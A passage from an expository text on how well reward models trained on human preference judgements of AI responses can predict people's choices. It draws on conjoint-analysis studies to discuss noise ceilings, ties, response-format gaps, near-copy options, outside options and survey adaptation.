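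Better questions may not raise a perfect model's score much. In *Who's to Blame for Survey Instability*, Jenke and King (2026) report that, across 53 surveys, an average of 23.0 per cent of respondents changed their answer when a two-option question was repeated. They estimate that between 11 and 33 per cent did so in an American election study from 1948. They reworded four questions from a national election survey to fix known faults, and none of the changes significantly affected how often people switched. They attribute much of the inconsistency to randomness in human decisions. Practice may help a little, since Orme notes that the first tasks in a survey are usually the noisiest.

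A repeat rate applies only to the response format used to measure it. In *Conjoint Analysis Reliability*, Reibstein, Bateson and Boulding (1988) compared three ways of collecting conjoint data across five product categories: rating whole products, filling in tables of trade-offs between two attributes, and comparing pairs. Most of the changes they made significantly affected reliability.

A high repeat rate does not show that people are reporting what they value. An annotator who always favours the longer response will repeat almost all her choices. Ghafouri and colleagues make a similar point about someone who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" when the developer meant something else. A reward model that has learned such habits can reach the noise ceiling, because the ceiling limits how well a model can predict choices in one format, whatever causes those choices.

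### Inconsistency and disagreement

Agreement can be low because individuals are inconsistent or because they want different things. The group of 100 people from the previous section shows the difference. Sixty of them pick A-type responses nine times in ten, and the other 40 do so one time in ten.

| | Chance of the same choice | Best possible accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One person, asked twice | 82% | 90%, for a model that knows each person's tastes |
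| Two people picked at random | 51% | 58%, for a pooled model |

These people are quite consistent, yet they agree with each other barely more often than chance. A personalised model could therefore predict their labels very well, although the 51 per cent agreement rate alone might suggest that the labels were nearly worthless. Better instructions would do little to help a pooled model. An agreement rate such as the 62.7 per cent that Bansal and colleagues found between human annotators doesn't show whether the annotators are inconsistent or have different preferences. To find out, a developer also needs repeat judgements from the same people.

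In 2021, Hashimoto, Bernstein and colleagues built a method on this idea called the disagreement deconvolution. They were concerned that systems for detecting toxic comments or misinformation often score highly on technical measures but disappoint the people who use them. Their method estimates how consistent each annotator's own answers are to separate stable opinions from noise.

### How often annotators repeat judgements of AI responses

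Few preference datasets allow such estimates, because the same annotator rarely judges the same response twice. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) is a small exception. Its 87 participants compared chatbot answers to questions from their own past chats. One answer in each pair drew on stored information about the participant and the other did not. Three days later, ten participants judged 75 of the pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response in 51 cases, or 68 per cent. When they had first called a response "much better", they repeated the preference in 34 of 46 cases (74 per cent), compared with 17 of 29 (59 per cent) for "slightly better".

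The researchers tested their reward model only on the "much better" pairs, where it was right 72.8 per cent of the time. They describe this as approaching the repeat rate of 73.9 per cent, but under the two-option formula, that repeat rate is compatible with a ceiling as high as 85 per cent. Participants could also answer "about the same" the second time, which seems to have counted as a change and would make them look less consistent. But the researchers tested the model on people who were not in its training data, so differences in taste could lower its ceiling. The repeat rate is too uncertain to show whether the model is close to its limit, because it comes from only 46 repeated judgements by ten people and has a margin of error of at least 13 percentage points.

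The model's accuracy rose to 88.8 per cent on the quarter of pairs where it was most confident. Some of these choices are evidently much easier to predict than others, even among pairs with a strong stated preference.

Ratings can be unstable too. In PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of chatbot responses, Ghafouri and colleagues found 683 pairs of near-identical items scored by the same annotator. In 136 of those pairs, the scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. One annotator gave the same reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100. These figures don't directly give a ceiling for predicting choices, because a 15-point change reverses a preference only if the other response has a similar score.

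### Options that are easy to predict

A tester can also raise the hit rate by using choices that are easier to predict. One option dominates another if it is at least as good on every attribute and better on at least one. At the same rent, a quiet, safe, renovated flat dominates a noisy, unsafe, shabby one. A model can predict this choice if it scores quiet, safety and good repair as desirable, even if it is wrong about how much of one people would give up for another. The choice between two AI responses can be just as easy to predict if one is wrong, rude and badly laid out and the other has none of these faults.

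Orme therefore advises against holdout tasks in which everyone agrees on the best option. For three options, he suggests aiming for a split of about 50, 30 and 20 per cent. A pooled model's hit rate on such a task can be at most 50 per cent, while a model of individuals could do much better. A stricter approach is to use Pareto-optimal sets, in which no option dominates another, so every choice involves a trade-off.

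In the 1980s, marketing researchers disagreed about whether a model fitted to ordinary conjoint profiles, some of them dominated, could predict choices from Pareto-optimal sets. Johnson, Meyer and Ghose argued from simulations in 1986 that it would do poorly. That year, Huber and Hansen found that asking respondents about closely matched pairs improved predictions of other close choices.

*Conjoint Internal Validity Under Alternative Profile Presentations* (Green, Helsen and Shandler, 1988) tested this with 120 business students in three groups of 40. Each student rated descriptions of 32 student flats, which differed in rent and six other attributes, such as noise and walking time to classes. For the first group, rent varied independently of quality, and 11 of the 32 flats were dominated on the other six attributes. For the second and third groups, better flats cost more, and none of the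 third group's flats was dominated on those six attributes. All the students then ranked the same four sets of four new flats, which followed the third group's rules.

| Flats used to fit the model | Adjusted R² | Correct first choices, out of 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Rent independent of quality, some flats dominated | 0.713 | 1.95 |
| Rent rises with quality | 0.454 | 1.75 |
| Rent rises with quality, no flats dominated | 0.439 | 1.73 |

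Adjusted R² is the share of the variation in ratings that a model accounts for, corrected for the number of coefficients. The models fitted the first group's ratings much better than the other groups' ratings, but their accuracy in predicting later choices did not differ significantly between the first group and the others. Guessing would have given one correct first choice out of four.

The result counts against the view that a model needs close choices in its training data to predict close choices in the test. It isn't conclusive, because groups of 40 are too small to rule out a modest difference, and Huber and Hansen had used a different kind of interview, with graded comparisons of pairs. The first group had a higher R² because its ratings were more spread out. The typical error in the fitted ratings was about the same size in all three groups, so it left a smaller share of the first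 group's variation unexplained. A reward model could likewise look better on a test with large gaps in quality without being any more precise.

### Ties and current reward-model scores

*DualEval*, by Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), shows how much remains uncertain about current scores. It tests two reward models using votes from Arena, a site where people compare responses from different AI systems. One is a public model from the Skywork family. The other is a larger model that Arena built for its own use and trained on more than five million human preference pairs.

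| Type of prompt | Pairs | Public model | Arena's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 195 | 57.3% | 73.9% |
| Mathematics | 120 | 70.8% | 87.5% |
| Other expert knowledge | 200 | 65.5% | 71.5% |
| Everyday requests | 376 | 59.6% | 74.2% |

Each percentage has a margin of error of about 4 to 8 points. Arena's model did better on every type of prompt, but its training pairs probably also came from Arena, so its lead may partly reflect the habits of people who vote there. Li and colleagues don't report how often a second vote on the same pair would give the same result, so the ceilings are unknown. Arena's model may judge mathematics better than code, or voters may be more predictable when one answer is correct. The ceiling for the mathematics pairs can't be far below 87.5 per cent, since a model has reached that score.

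The figures cover only votes with a clear winner, and the researchers don't say how many ties they dropped. Suppose voters call 30 of 100 pairs a tie and a model picks the winner in 52 of the other 70. Its accuracy is 74 per cent without the ties. If each tie counts as half a correct prediction, its accuracy is 67 per cent. If the model must also predict ties and never does, its accuracy is 52 per cent. Dropping ties also tends to remove the closest pairs, so a perfect model could score higher on those that remain.

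The treatment of ties has an even larger effect on agreement between people. In *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), human annotators comparing research ideas gave the same verdict 44.0 per cent of the time and opposite verdicts only 10 per cent of the time. In the remaining cases, one annotator called a tie and the other did not. The agreement rate is therefore 44 per cent if only identical verdicts count, 90 per cent if everything except opposite verdicts counts, and at most 81 per cent after dropping every pair that either annotator called a tie. An agreement rate can help to locate a reward model's ceiling only if the tester treated ties the same way in calculating both that rate and the model's score.

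## Does a model fitted to one response format predict another?

Annotators can pick the better of two responses, score each response separately, or rank several at once. A reward model that has learned their preferences (preference recovery) should predict their answers in all three formats reasonably well, while one that has learned patterns specific to its training format (format fitting) should be less accurate in the others. The format gap measures this loss as the model's accuracy on held-out answers in its training format minus its accuracy on the same people's answers in another format.

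### Measuring the format gap

Suppose that a group of annotators compares some pairs of responses and scores the responses in other pairs one at a time, from 1 to 7. A researcher trains one reward model on the comparisons and another on the scores, then tests each on held-out answers of both kinds. For a scored pair, a prediction is right if the model favours the response to which the annotator gave the higher score, and the researcher leaves out ties. The results might look like these invented ones:

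| | Accuracy on comparisons | Accuracy on scored pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Model trained on comparisons | 74% | 66% |
| Model trained on scores | 70% | 69% |

The model trained on comparisons has a format gap of 8 points. Some of this gap may not be due to format fitting, because annotators may be less consistent when they give scores, which would lower the noise ceiling for any model. The model trained on scores is also less accurate on the scored pairs, so its gap is −1 point. Averaging the two gaps cancels any difference in difficulty between the tests and gives 3.5 points.

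A positive average gap suggests that the model has fitted the response format, but an average of zero doesn't prove that it has recovered people's preferences. People who favour confident answers when they compare two responses may also favour them when they score one, and a model that had learned this habit would pass both tests. The researcher also needs the same annotators in both formats, because two groups with different tastes could produce a gap even if the format had no effect.

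A difference in scale alone can produce a gap in log-loss, but not in hit rate. Louviere, Fox and Moore (1993), in *Cross-task validity comparisons of stated preference choice models*, compared logit models fitted to several measures of preference and found that the estimated attribute effects were equivalent up to a rescaling. In such a case, a researcher could estimate one multiplier from a few answers in the new format, apply it to all the model's scores, and see how much of the log-loss gap remains.

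### Ratings and choices in conjoint studies

Marketing researchers who compare ratings with choices have usually tested models fitted to each on choices, since their clients want to predict purchases. These tests, which correspond to the left-hand column of the table above, show whether ratings predict choices as well as other choices do, but not whether a model fitted to ratings would predict held-out ratings better than a model fitted to choices.

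Elrod, Louviere and Davey (1992) asked students to judge flats that differed in rent, number of bedrooms, distance from the university and safety. Each student rated some flats, made choices for fitting the models, then made more choices for testing them. The researchers moved the rents up or down by $20 and the distances by 0.2 miles to avoid repeating the same few figures. They fitted three models to the ratings and four to the choices. Both groups of models predicted the shares of the held-out choices well, and neither was consistently better.

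The models fitted to choices had the advantage of being tested in the same format, so this result counts against a large format gap. But the researchers also fitted a separate ratings model to each student, while they pooled all the students' choices to fit the choice models. The individual detail in the ratings models may have made up for the change of format. The researchers also scored the models on shares, where errors about different people can cancel out.

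The later *Issues in the use of ratings-based versus choice-based conjoint analysis* (Karniouchina, Moore and colleagues, 2009) found small differences between the two kinds of model. Brand tended to matter more in models fitted to ratings, and price more in models fitted to choices. The researchers attribute this to compatibility between the attribute and the task. Prices are easy to compare side by side, while brand names bring many associations that are harder to compare. Both kinds of model still predicted the same best-selling products, and they predicted similar shares when the researchers left out the option to keep shopping. The choice-based models had slightly higher hit rates for individuals.

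The advantage was larger in one half of an experiment with cola drinkers and absent in the other. Baier, Pełka and colleagues (2016), in *TCA/HB Compared to CBC/HB for Predicting Choices Among Multi-Attributed Products*, ran the experiment with students at two universities near the German–Polish border. In each country, one group sorted 25 descriptions of colas by preference, and another made 18 choices, each among four colas and the option of taking none. Everyone then answered the same eight holdout tasks, and the researchers analyzed both kinds of data with hierarchical Bayes.

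| Hit rate | Germany, fitted to rankings | Germany, fitted to choices | Poland, fitted to rankings | Poland, fitted to choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only tasks where the person chose a cola | 64.8% | 72.6% | 37.8% | 32.3% |
| All tasks | 45.6% | 71.0% | 33.9% | 33.5% |

On test tasks where people chose a cola, the model fitted to choices scored about 8 points higher in Germany than the model fitted to rankings. In Poland the model fitted to rankings scored higher, but Baier and colleagues report only the German difference as statistically significant. They attribute the low Polish scores to careless answers, because some respondents always picked the first cola or left the descriptions nearly in their original order. They conclude that motivating respondents would improve prediction more than better statistics would. In both countries, price mattered more in the choice data than in the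 ranking data, but this may be partly because the researchers constrained the price estimates in the ranking data.

Different students did the ranking and the choosing, so neither German figure is a format gap as defined above. Asioli, Næs and colleagues also used separate groups in *Comparison of rating-based and choice-based conjoint analysis models*, where 101 Norwegians rated iced coffees and 102 others chose among them. Using separate groups keeps one task from influencing the other, but any difference in the results may then come from the people as well as the format.

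Doing one task can affect the answers to the next. *The Effectiveness of Alternative Preference Elicitation Procedures in Predicting Choice*, by Joel Huber and colleagues, used a large national survey to compare several kinds of question, including direct questions about each attribute, comparisons of pairs and judgements of whole products. It reports that judgements of whole products predicted choices significantly better when they came after the other tasks than when they came first. A fair test of the format gap therefore has to vary the order of the tasks, or an effect of practice could be mistaken for an effect of format.

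In the same survey, models combining several kinds of question consistently predicted choices better than models based on one, and the best model used all three. The researchers concluded that each kind of question captures a different aspect of how people choose. That is plausible, but combining the questions would also help if they all measured the same values with separate random errors.

Baier and colleagues list seven earlier comparisons, including the one with student flats and one that William Moore published in 2004, and say that choice-based models did better in many cases. The evidence supports a modest advantage for choice-based models in predicting other choices. It doesn't show how much of that advantage comes from using the same format for fitting and testing, because a method that measured preferences better in general would also have done well on these tests.

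### Scores and comparisons of AI responses

Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, collected both kinds of judgement for responses from Alpaca-7B, a small language model. Thirteen annotators compared 500 pairs of responses, and could call the two equal. Thirteen others scored the same responses one at a time from 1 to 7. Four people judged each item, and the researchers combined the answers of three. They then used the scores to choose a winner in each pair, counting equal scores as a tie. They also asked GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, for both kinds of judgement.

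| Verdict from scores and verdict from comparison | Human annotators, 500 pairs | GPT-3.5, 42,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Same verdict | 40.6% | 42.0% |
| A tie in one format, a winner in the other | 45.0% | 49.1% |
| Opposite winners | 14.2% | 8.9% |

Human annotators' verdicts differed between the two formats on 59.4 per cent of pairs. (The paper's introduction gives 58 per cent, but in its tables that is the figure for GPT-3.5.) Most of these differences involved a tie. About 80 per cent of the individual scores were above 4, so many pairs had tied scores even when annotators who saw both items together preferred one. Among pairs with a winner in both formats, the winners differed 34 per cent of the time. Unrelated verdicts would have differed on about half of those pairs, so the formats share some information, but not a great deal.

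It is harder to say how much of the disagreement comes from the format. Bansal and colleagues measured agreement within the comparison format by checking one annotator's verdict against the majority verdict of three others, with half a point when only one of the two verdicts was a tie. Agreement was 62.7 per cent. The same rule applied to the table above gives 40.6 plus half of 45.0, or 63.1 per cent. Agreement between the two formats was therefore about as high as agreement between one annotator and the majority of three others who had answered the same question.

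The format may still have had an effect. The cross-format figure compares two combined verdicts, which should contain less random error than one person's answer, so without a format effect it should be higher than 62.7 per cent. But the 59.4 per cent can't be taken as the share of judgements that changed because the question changed, since it also reflects inconsistency, differences between two groups of 13 people, and the coarseness of a seven-point scale.

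When the formats gave opposite winners, the two responses' scores were closer than when the formats agreed, and the annotators who compared them were more divided. Noise would produce this pattern. The pattern also fits the researchers' explanation that annotators give more weight to a particular quality when a decision is close, and that the format affects which quality.

The paper gives little evidence that any particular quality explains the results. The abstract says annotators rated denser responses higher but preferred accuracy in comparisons. In an example in the main text, however, the annotators comparing responses preferred the denser one and found the other dull, while those scoring responses marked the denser one down. Length doesn't explain the results either, since the responses that human annotators preferred and rejected had the same average length, 49.5 words.

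In another check on 500 pairs, annotators saw both responses together but scored each from 1 to 7. The resulting verdicts differed from those based on separate scores 58 per cent of the time, although the scale was the same. Seeing an alternative may change how people judge a response. But the separate scores were also noisy. One annotator's score differed from the rounded average of three others by 1.08 points on average, which is enough to reverse the verdict on many close pairs.

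The researchers then tested whether the response format mattered for a reward model. They had too few human judgements for training, so they trained one model on 24,600 scores from GPT-3.5 and another on 46,500 of its comparisons. Each reward model picked the best of 64 Alpaca responses to each of 553 new instructions. Human judges evaluated the selected responses against those of DaVinci-003, a stronger OpenAI model, either by comparing the two directly or by scoring them separately. A response picked at random from the 64 won 33.9 per cent of the direct comparisons. The table shows how many percentage points each reward model added to the random pick's win rate.

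| Reward model | Gain when judges compared responses | Gain when judges scored responses |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on comparisons | 11.2 | 4.3 |
| Trained on scores | 5.3 | 5.0 |

The model trained on comparisons looks about twice as useful as the model trained on scores when both are tested on comparisons, but the two are about equal when tested on scores. Averaging the two format gaps, as in the invented example, gives a 3.3-point advantage for matching the training format to the test format.

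With 553 instructions, each win rate has a margin of error of up to about 4 points, so the score-trained model's 0.7-point lead under scoring could easily be due to chance. But the same pattern appeared with GPT-3.5 as the judge, with a different reward model, and when the researchers converted the training scores into comparisons. The last result makes it unlikely that the training formula caused the difference. Because GPT-3.5 supplied the training data, the reward model could not simply have learned the human judges' tastes, so that can't explain their verdicts.

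### From two options to many

A reward model trained on pairs may have to predict which of several responses a person would choose. The logit formula makes a strong assumption about how the two are related. Dividing the probability of A by the probability of B removes the sum that they share, leaving

P(A) / P(B) = exp(V_A − V_B)

The ratio of A choices to B choices depends only on A and B, so if people choose A twice as often as B, adding any third option should not change that ratio. Economists call this property independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA).

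It fails when one option is a near-copy of another. If 60 of 100 users prefer a short answer and 40 prefer a long one, adding a second short answer that differs from the first by a few words divides the 60 between the two short answers, while the other 40 still choose the long one.

| | Short answer | Its near-copy | Long answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a model fitted to pairs predicts | 37.5% | 37.5% | 25% |
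| What the users choose | 30% | 30% | 40% |

The model fits the pairs perfectly, with either short answer beating the long one 60 to 40 and the two short answers tying. No number of held-out pairs would reveal the mistake, because it appears only when people choose among three answers.

On the three-way task, the model would also have a lower hit rate than one that always picked the long answer. That isn't a reason for an assistant to give the long answer, since 60 of the 100 users would still rather have a short one. Accuracy can drop on larger sets because votes split, even if nobody's preferences change. Researchers can reduce the problem by modelling people individually, because much of it comes from treating users with different tastes as one average user.

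Near-copies are a long-standing problem in conjoint analysis, where two versions of one product can appear in the same forecast. In a 1992 study of flats, Elrod and colleagues addressed it by adding terms that let one flat's attributes affect another's appeal. "Avoiding IIA Meltdown", which Greg Allenby and colleagues presented at the 2004 Sawtooth Software conference, also dealt with near-copies. The problem may be worse for best-of-N sampling, because all the candidates come from one AI system and many say nearly the same thing.

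Decoy effects work in the opposite direction. A decoy is an option that is clearly worse than one of the others but not clearly worse than the rest. Suppose users find it hard to choose between a thorough answer and a brief one, and a third answer copies the thorough one but adds an obvious mistake. Hardly anyone chooses the faulty copy, but more people may choose the thorough answer than before because it is plainly better than the copy. The logit model can't reproduce this, because in that model a new option can only take choices away from the existing ones. A researcher can test for both effects by showing people the same two responses with and without a third, and checking whether the ratio of choices between the original two changes.

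A developer makes the same assumption when splitting a ranking into pairs, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT. The annotator judged each response with the others in view, and she might have answered differently if she had seen only two.

*Are Healthcare Choices Predictable?* (de Bekker-Grob, Swait and colleagues, 2019) tested whether the number of options matters in practice, using six choice experiments on influenza vaccination and bowel cancer screening. For each topic, the researchers randomly assigned 1,200 people to versions with different numbers of options per task. They then tried to predict a choice designed to mimic the real decision.

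The number of options did not affect whether the models correctly predicted the overall result, provided that they allowed for differences between people in both preferences and scale, meaning how consistently people answer. Without the allowance for scale, random answers can look like weak preferences. For predicting individuals' choices, tasks with three options seemed most promising, and the best model was right over 93 per cent of the time. That accuracy is less impressive if most people made the same choice. If 90 per cent of people accepted a vaccine, a model that always predicted acceptance would be right 90 per cent of the time.

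These results are encouraging for predicting choices across set sizes, but the options were short descriptions of a vaccine or a test, with attributes that the researchers had chosen and varied. They are weaker evidence for sets of long AI responses in which several are near-copies. The best individual model also added random terms to the plain logit used for reward models, and these terms can relax IIA.

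### Better, or good enough?

A pairwise choice shows which response a person prefers, but not whether she would accept either. Two excellent answers can differ in score by as much as two useless ones. Best-of-N sampling with a reward model trained only on pairs will always return a response, even if every candidate is bad.

Conjoint researchers deal with this by adding an outside option, which lets people choose none of the products. In the cola experiment, the model fitted to rankings could not predict a refusal, so every refusal counted as a miss, and the German hit rate fell from 64.8 to 45.6 per cent. This implies that the German students in that group refused all the colas in about 30 per cent of the tasks. The training data for the model fitted to choices included refusals, and that model's hit rate fell by less than 2 points.

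Surveys commonly let respondents reject every option in one of two ways. One is to list "none of these" alongside the other options. If a respondent chooses it, we learn that she found every option unacceptable, but not which one she disliked least. The other is a dual-response question, which first asks her to pick the best option and then asks whether she would really take it. This gives a comparison even when she refuses, though having just picked an option may make her reluctant to reject it. In both formats, respondents don't have to pay for the products they accept, so they may accept some that they would refuse to buy.

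Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, brought the outside option to reward models. An annotator sees one or more responses and can choose one or reject them all. Rejection has a utility of its own, which depends on the prompt, since people may tolerate small faults in a poem that they wouldn't tolerate in a factual answer. The model's normalised reward for a response is

R = (utility of the response) − (utility of rejecting everything)

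so rejection always has a reward of zero. With the usual Gumbel errors, the probability of choosing response i is

P(i) = exp(R_i) / (1 + sum of exp(R_j) over all the responses)

and the probability of rejecting everything is 1 divided by the same denominator. Training maximises the likelihood of the annotators' choices, as in an ordinary reward model.

Suppose two responses have rewards of 1 and −0.5. The model predicts that 63 per cent of annotators will choose the first, 14 per cent the second, and 23 per cent neither. Adding 5 to both rewards would leave an ordinary pairwise model's predictions unchanged, but here it would make rejecting both responses very unlikely. The outside option therefore fixes the zero point of the reward scale, which is arbitrary in a pairwise model. A positive reward means that more than half of annotators would accept the response if it were the only one on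 offer.

This works only if the developer keeps the rejections in their natural proportion. If annotators reject everything half the time, and the developer discards half of those cases to balance the data, every reward rises by ln 2, or about 0.69. A response with a true reward of −0.5 would then appear acceptable. Rho and Lee note that annotators for HelpSteer2-Preference, a public dataset, could mark both responses as invalid, but its creators removed those cases before training.

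The researchers worry mainly that best-of-N sampling can become less reliable as N grows. Suppose that every response to a hard prompt is unacceptable, and that the reward model wrongly gives 5 per cent of them a positive score. With one response, the chance of a false acceptance is 5 per cent. With 32, if the errors are independent, the chance that at least one gets a positive score is 1 − 0.95³², or 81 per cent, and the sampling procedure will then select such a response.

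Their remedy is to raise the threshold as the number of candidates grows. Let F(t) be the share of responses to hard prompts that score no higher than t. They choose the threshold for N candidates so that

F(threshold)^N = F(0)

In the example, F(0) is 0.95, and with 32 candidates the threshold has to exclude all but about 0.16 per cent of individual responses to keep the chance of a false acceptance at 5 per cent. The system generates candidates in batches, stops as soon as one passes, and can decline to answer if none does. One weakness is that the reward model identifies the hard prompts, so it may miss those whose responses it overrates most.

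Rho and Lee tested this on film reviews written by a small language model that they had trained to be positive. A sentiment classifier gave each review a true score between −1 and 1. They simulated all the annotators by adding Gumbel noise to these scores and to a rejection option fixed at zero.

| | Best of 32 | Two batches of 16, with raised thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable reviews wrongly approved | 210 | 63 |
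| Acceptable reviews wrongly rejected | 74 | 548 |
| Share of approved reviews that were acceptable | 88.0% | 94.3% |
| Share of acceptable reviews approved | 95.4% | 65.7% |

The higher thresholds cut false approvals by 70 per cent, but the system also rejected about a third of the acceptable reviews. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm a bad answer does compared with no answer. With the threshold at zero, the batches cut the average time from 7.98 to 6.16 seconds, but false approvals rose slightly, to 225.

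The simulated annotators followed the same formula as the reward model, so the experiment can't show whether human annotators reject responses in this way. The formula's assumption of IIA is a reason to doubt that they do. Rho and Lee call this assumption a tolerable approximation for responses to a single prompt, but it leads to odd predictions for near-copies. If a response has a reward of −2, the formula predicts that 88 per cent of people will reject it when it is the only one. It predicts that only 32 per cent will reject a whole set of 16 near-copies, although the extra copies offer nothing new. A researcher could test this by showing people a poor response alone, with one near-copy and with several, and recording how often they reject everything. If the rejection rate hardly falls as copies are added, a reward model fitted to one set size will wrongly predict what people accept in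 another.

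## Can people answer more consistently while revealing less?

People can change how they answer as they practice a task, even when the response format stays the same. This is called adaptation. Someone who chooses among laptops twenty times learns where to find the price, which features vary and how to decide quickly. Each answer adds information about what she values, but it also gives her practice at the task, and she may start using shortcuts that she would never use in a shop. Held-out tasks from the same survey are a poor check for adaptation because she answers them with the same shortcuts.

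### Shortcuts learned during a survey

*The More You Ask, the Less You Get* (Li, Krefeld-Schwalb and Wall, 2022) describes an experiment in which people chose 144 times between $20 now and a larger sum later. Since the $20 never changed, participants could ignore it and work out how many dollars they would earn per day of waiting. That rule is quick and produces consistent answers. But decisions about saving or paying off a credit card seldom involve the same immediate sum, so the rule may not predict them well.

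To look for such shortcuts, Li and colleagues had 300 people make 32 choices between a smaller sum soon and a larger sum later. Participants had to open boxes on the screen to see the amounts and delays. Some saw the delays in days and others saw the same delays in hours. On average, participants opened boxes 8.9 times for the first choice and 4.9 times for the last. During the first 16 choices, people who saw hours increasingly compared the two delays, while people who saw days increasingly compared the two amounts. The arbitrary choice of unit had affected which shortcut they learned.

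It is less clear how much these habits changed the choices. People who saw hours were less willing to wait, but this difference did not grow significantly over the first 16 choices, so it may have been an immediate reaction to the large numbers. People who came to compare amounts more also tended to become more patient (a correlation of 0.31), which is better evidence of an effect. The last 16 choices repeated the first 16 with slightly different sums, and participants were as consistent on later questions as on earlier ones, so a researcher who looked only at repeated choices would have seen no sign that participants were using less of the information.

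An invented example shows how extra questions can make a forecast worse. Suppose that a shopper gives price a weight of 1 when she buys a laptop. She gives it the same weight in the first survey question, but the weight rises by 0.05 with each further question as she comes to rely on price. Each answer gives the analyst an estimate of her current weight with an error variance of 1, and the analyst averages the estimates from n questions. The expected squared error is 1/n for the average weight she used in the survey. For the weight she uses in a shop, it is

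1/n + (0.05 × (n − 1) / 2)²

| Questions | Error for the survey | Error for the shop |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| 20 | 0.05 | 0.28 |

Going from 10 questions to 20 halves the error for the survey and nearly doubles the error for the shop. Held-out tasks spread through the survey would show only the improvement. If her weight did not drift, more questions would reduce both errors.

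### Twenty choices among laptops

The most direct evidence from conjoint analysis comes from an experiment that Liu Yang, Olivier Toubia and Martijn de Jong published in 2015 and Li and colleagues later reanalysed. Seventy people made 20 choices, each among four Dell computers that differed in six attributes, while a device tracked their eye movements. They also made a separate choice among six computers, either before or after the 20. One participant would receive a computer he or she had chosen, and the separate choice was 20 times as likely as any of the others to determine which one.

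The participants looked at 77 per cent of the available information on the first question and 61 per cent on the last, and they concentrated increasingly on a few attributes. Li and colleagues fitted the model again after each question, using all the answers up to that point. They then calculated the average probability that it gave to the computer each person picked from the set of six. (They call this a hit rate, but it isn't the share of choices predicted correctly.)

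| When people chose among the six computers | Highest average probability | Questions used to reach it |
|---|---|---|
| After the 20 choices | 69% | 6 |
| Before the 20 choices | 56% | 3 |

Guessing would have given 17 per cent. In both groups, answers to later questions made the predictions worse. The estimated partworths also shifted. Large screens were worth more than small ones until about the eighth question, and then the difference disappeared.

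Li and colleagues attribute the decline to adaptation. In their analysis, more concentrated attention was associated with poorer prediction, but the association narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance, and adding attention to their statistical model explained only 3 per cent more of the variation. The sample was small, especially once divided between the two orders. Everyone also answered the 20 questions in the same sequence, so the decline could come from something peculiar to the later questions rather than from practice. An average probability also falls if the model's predictions become less confident, even if they rank the six computers just as well.

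The results for people who chose among the six computers last are somewhat puzzling. These people had already practised on 20 similar choices, and if they had carried their shortcuts over, their later answers should have been more useful than their earlier ones. Perhaps the larger set and the better chance of receiving the computer made them decide more carefully again.

Li and colleagues also analysed two studies of patience, in which people answered 20 questions about smaller sums sooner and larger sums later. In a study of 1,308 people, predictions of their answers to a different set of questions about money were most accurate after seven to nine questions, then got worse. For self-reported habits such as flossing and smoking, and for the credit scores of 417 people in the other study, predictions from the main measure of patience levelled off after six or seven questions. These surveys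 adapted each question to earlier answers, which made the options harder to tell apart as the survey went on. That difficulty may have made later answers noisier. Overall, the evidence that extra questions soon stop helping is stronger than the evidence that they do harm.

### Scale in a survey and in a market

A change of setting can also alter scale, the size of utility differences relative to random error. With γ for the scale and Δ for the difference in value between two options, the logit probability of choosing the better one is

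P = 1 / (1 + exp(−γΔ))

If Δ is 2 and the scale γ is 1, people choose the weaker option 12 per cent of the time. They choose it 27 per cent of the time if γ is 0.5, and only 2 per cent of the time if γ is 2. The values are the same in all three cases, so a model with the correct values scores the same option higher each time.

An easy task can raise the scale. If a survey describes two products in a few words, respondents may easily apply one rule throughout, though they would hesitate more in front of the real products. *The Strategic Implications of Scale in Choice-Based Conjoint Analysis* (Hauser, Eggers and Selove, 2019) tested this with smartwatches that varied in colour, face, band and price. Respondents repeatedly chose among three watches and said whether they would buy their choice. In the cheapest version of the survey, the descriptions were mostly text and the answers had no consequences.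 In the most carefully designed version, respondents saw realistic images and had a small chance of receiving a watch based on their answers.

Three weeks later, the same people chose from a mock market of twelve watches, with the option of buying none. The main comparison covers 275 people from the cheap survey and 270 from the careful one. The researchers set the scale of the cheap survey at 1 and measured the other surveys' scales relative to it.

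| | Scale in the survey | Scale in the market | Hit rate in the survey | Hit rate in the market |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text, no consequences | 1.00 | 0.35 | 64% | 24% |
| Realistic images, possible prize | 0.86 | 0.61 | 77% | 39% |

The hit rates for the survey and the market are not directly comparable, because the survey had four possible answers and the market had thirteen. Random guessing would be right 25 per cent of the time in the survey and 7.7 per cent in the market. Suppose a person's favourite beats every rival by the same amount. If she picks it 77 per cent of the time from four options, the logit formula implies she would pick it only 46 per cent of the time from thirteen. A rate of 64 per cent would become 31 per cent. The observed rates were about 7 points below these predictions in both groups, so the larger number of options alone could explain much of the apparent drop.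 The calculation is rough, because a favourite does not beat all its real rivals by the same amount.

The estimates of scale already allow for the number of options. The scale in the market was about a third of the scale in the cheap survey and about 71 per cent of the scale in the careful one. If a model fitted to the cheap survey predicts that 12 per cent of people will choose the weaker of two watches, the adjusted figure for the market is 33 per cent. The same prediction from a model fitted to the careful survey would become 19 per cent. When the researchers tested each improvement on its own, realistic images raised the market scale from 0.35 to 0.53, and the possible prize raised it to 0.41.

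Hauser and colleagues suggest that the cheap survey had the higher scale because text is easier to answer consistently. Their figures support this only weakly. They fix the weight of price at 1 in each survey, so their scale measures the effect of price relative to random error. Respondents in the careful survey cared more about the band and the face relative to price. When the importance of all four attributes is added up and multiplied by the scale, the two surveys are nearly the same, at about 5.7 for the cheap one and 5.5 for the careful one. The cheap survey also had a lower hit rate on its own questions. The drop in scale between the survey and the market is a stronger finding, because the researchers assumed that each person had the same relative values in both.

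This drop matters for decisions that depend on probabilities. Hauser and colleagues worked out what a firm should do if its rival has already launched a watch in silver, the more popular colour. At a relative scale of 0.8, the firm does better with gold (a profit of 81 on their index, against 73 for silver), because two similar watches would drive each other's prices down. At 0.4, buyers are less sensitive to price, and the firm does better by also choosing silver (113 against 107). A hit rate doesn't depend on scale, so it wouldn't show this difference.

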